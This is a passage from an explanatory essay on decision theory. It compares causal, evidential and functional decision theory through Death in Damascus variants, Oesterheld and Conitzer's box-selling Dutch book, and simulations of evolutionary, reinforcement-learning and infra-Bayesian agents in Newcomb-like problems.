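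The result depends largely on the test. Schwarz's test ignores how an agent came to face a problem, which causal theorists think the agent should ignore too, while averages over a population take it into account. Critics of causal decision theory have therefore looked for cases in which a causal agent turns down an option that is plainly available and better.

### Death and the one-dollar coin

*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes an agent who values survival at $1,000 and can pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death has foreseen the choice, so the agent dies either way. The case shows how unstable causal deliberation can be.

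Suppose the agent begins 90% confident that they will stay. They should then think that Death is 90% likely to be in Damascus, so staying is worth $100 and fleeing is worth $899. Given this result, a causal agent who expects to do whatever scores best must think it more likely that they will flee, and therefore more likely that Death will be in Aleppo. That lowers the value of fleeing, so the agent has to calculate again.

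In Joyce's theory, this continues until both options are worth the same, here $499.50 by the causal formula, and the agent may then take either. According to *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory settles only what the agent should believe at this point, not what to do. On either view, the agent values each option at about $500 despite knowing that it will leave them dead.

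Ahmed devised a case in 2014 in which this mismatch is costly. Fleeing is now free, and a stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can foresee whether the agent will buy the coin, but not how it will land. An agent who lets the coin pick the city therefore has an even chance of survival:

| | Value by the causal formula | What the agent can actually expect |
|---|---|---|
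| Go to the better-looking city without the coin | At least $500 | $0 |
| Buy the coin and follow it | $499 | $499 |

Death is in one of the two cities, so at least one city has a 50% or better chance of being safe, which makes the causal value in the first row at least $500. The causal agent keeps their dollar and dies. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational" in their version, which values survival at $1,000,000.

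Causal theorists can reply that the coin can only send the agent to Damascus or Aleppo, and the agent can go to either for free. Buying the coin doesn't cause Death to be anywhere else. Gibbard and Harper said of the original story that whatever the man decides, he will have reason to think he would have lived longer by doing the opposite, which suggests that the problem is his situation, not the theory. That seems reasonable when every option leads to death, but it is less convincing when the agent knows that one option gives an even chance of survival.

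Some causal theorists might hope to escape with a better account of unstable deliberation. Levinstein and Soares add a case, Death on Olympus, in which no such account would help. As well as staying or fleeing for free, the agent can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Anyone who dies there gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501:

| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
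|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Climbing is worse than either alternative wherever Death is, so every standard version of causal decision theory rejects it. Death will be wherever the agent goes, so agents who stay or flee get $0 and those who climb get $500. Evidential decision theory and FDT recommend climbing.

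The Olympus case puts less pressure on two-boxers than the coin case does. Climbing, like one-boxing, leaves people richer but is worse in every column of the payoff table, so a committed two-boxer can refuse to climb for the same reason they refuse to one-box. If Death is waiting on Olympus, the agent would live by staying at home.

### A bet that loses money

In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent leaves with at least $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, wanted a case in which a causal agent chooses to lose money even though it could walk away without a loss. They also thought such a case would matter more in practice, because somebody would have an incentive to set it up.

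A seller offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer is indifferent to risk and has no way of choosing at random. The contents depend on the forecast like this:

| Seller's forecast | Buyer's probability for it | Box 1 | Box 2 |
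|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer takes box 1 | p₁ | $0 | $3 |
| Buyer takes box 2 | p₂ | $3 | $0 |
| Buyer takes neither | p₀ | $3 | $3 |

For a causal agent, the probability that box 1 is full is p₀ + p₂, and for box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1, these two sums add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. So at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of being full. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the agent buys it.

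But the seller has probably predicted which box the agent will buy, so that box has only a 25% chance of containing the money. The buyer therefore loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Evidential decision theory and FDT recommend buying nothing. After paying the dollar, even the causal buyer agrees with the seller that the purchase loses money on average, because buying the box is evidence that it is empty.

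Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn this average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will put the boxes on sale on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit in advance to refusing the boxes. A causal agent expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. Anyone who refused both offers would have lost nothing.

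Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. This one doesn't require a perfect predictor, and the seller doesn't have to predict whether the buyer will pay on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute the loss to Tuesday's choice, because an evidential agent who expected to reason causally on Tuesday would also pay to avoid that choice.

### How a causal theorist can answer

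The seller needs very little accuracy to make money, which counts against the answer that nobody could predict a causal agent well enough. Suppose she is right 55% of the time about which box the agent will buy, and puts $2.10 in the other one instead of $3. The causal agent still expects to gain at least ½ × $2.10 − $1 = $0.05, but loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people. If the agent is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

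The agent might toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the toss, the chosen box contains $3 half the time, and the agent makes an average profit of $0.50. But an agent who follows orthodox causal decision theory never strictly prefers tossing a coin to taking the better-looking box. At best the agent is indifferent, so the theory permits never randomising. The seller can also announce that she will empty both boxes if she sees the agent choose at random. Randomising then *causes* a loss, so the causal agent avoids it and faces the original choice again.

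*Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* defends causal agents in a closely related case, the Frustrater, by arguing that a risk-averse agent could have good reason to prefer the safe option it includes. The paper accepts that risk aversion can't explain all of causal decision theory's problems. Risk aversion doesn't help in Oesterheld and Conitzer's bet, where the buyer is indifferent to risk by stipulation.

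A causal theorist can also repeat Lewis's complaint about unequal opportunities. Someone who predictably buys nothing usually has two full boxes to choose from and passes up a certain profit of $2, while someone who predictably buys a box usually has one full box and one empty one. The person who buys nothing therefore ends up with more money despite wasting a better opportunity.

That answer works equally well for Tuesday and for Newcomb's problem, but not for Monday, when the causal agent pays $0.20 to avoid making a choice that will be rational by their own theory. The causal theorist can accept the payment, as Burgess and Joyce accept precommitment, and say that agents sometimes have reason to restrict their later choices. But here the conflict between earlier and later selves leads to a guaranteed loss that refusing both offers would have avoided. The bet doesn't prove that one-boxing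 is right, and Oesterheld and Conitzer consider whether a modified causal theory could avoid the loss and still recommend taking both boxes.

### Programmed agents

Some researchers have tried to settle this question with simulations. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) made programmed agents compete in populations where high scorers multiplied and low scorers died out.

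In the first game, 10,000 agents play a prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, as causal agents would, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Before choosing, each player receives a signal of the opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents work out that they should cooperate when the signal is "FDT" and defect otherwise.

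In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. Each generation plays 100 rounds, after which the program copies 1% of the agents, removes 1% and changes a further 0.1% to a random type. FDT agents take over the population. If the random changes continue, they do so even when causal agents start with a large majority. If the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect and do no better than causal agents.

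The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, prizes of 10,000 and 1,000, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. FDT agents average 9,910 a round and causal agents 1,100, so FDT agents again take over quickly. When Topper ran the game six times with random prizes and random accuracies above 50%, FDT agents quickly dominated in three. In problems where leaving the smaller prize doesn't raise average winnings, FDT agents take it too, and the two types do equally well.

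Topper hoped to settle the issue "empirically", but the program assumes a predictor whose forecasts match the agents' actual policies with a fixed accuracy. The averages follow from that assumption, and a two-boxer would have calculated the same ones in advance. Selection also cannot show why an agent leaves the smaller prize. A program with no decision theory that always left it when the other box was full would do as well as FDT in the second game whenever leaving it is profitable.

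In a third game, agents try to guess two thirds of the average guess, and the population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% causal agents. The causal agents have an extra disadvantage because Topper programmed them to ignore other causal agents when estimating the average, which Topper concedes is "perhaps rather shallow". A causal agent can predict that others who reason as it does will make similar guesses without believing that its own guess influences theirs.

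Reinforcement learning is a closer test of what agents would learn for themselves. A learner tries different acts, records the rewards and shifts towards the acts that have brought higher rewards. In *Reinforcement learning in newcomblike environments* (2021), James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied such learners in settings where the rewards can depend on the learner's policy as well as its acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues report in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) that Bell and colleagues proved that learners who estimate the value of each act can settle only on ratifiable policies, and may never reach the best one.

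Suppose that a learner in Newcomb's problem currently takes one box 90% of the time, and that the predictor reads this policy and fills the opaque box with probability 0.9. The box is then equally likely to be full whichever choice the learner makes on a given round. One-boxing averages $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000, so the learner shifts towards two-boxing, and the predictor responds by filling the box less often. Each switch to two-boxing still gains the learner $1,000, but it ends up always taking both boxes and getting only $1,000.

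The result would be different if the predictor forecast each individual choice, including those the learner makes at random. The averages the learner recorded would then match the evidential formula, and it would learn to take one box. The choice a learner settles on therefore depends on what the predictor forecasts, which leaves open whether two-boxing or one-boxing is rational.

Aryal and colleagues built a different kind of agent. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep several hypotheses in play without giving them probabilities, and chooses the policy whose worst case is best. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy R reads p and fills the opaque box with probability

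q = (2R − 1)p + (1 − R)

The agent's average payoff is 10q + (1 − p), where p is the probability that it takes one box and q is the probability that the opaque box is full. Raising p from 0 to 1 changes this payoff by 10(2R − 1) − 1, which is positive when the predictor's accuracy, R, is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it, which is the best policy in each case.

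This predictor also reads the policy, but the learner ended up with $1,000 and the agent did not. The agent compared whole policies and took into account how the forecast would change with each, while the learner compared acts under the policy it already had. The researchers also gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to discover.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent chooses optimally and "for the correct reason", whereas a causal agent would miss the large reward. But their agent selects its policy and passes it to the environment, where the predictor reads it and fills the box. Selecting the policy therefore causes the prediction, as binding oneself in advance does. A causal theorist would recommend the same policy. The simulation doesn't test what an agent should do if it starts deliberating only after the predictor has filled the box.
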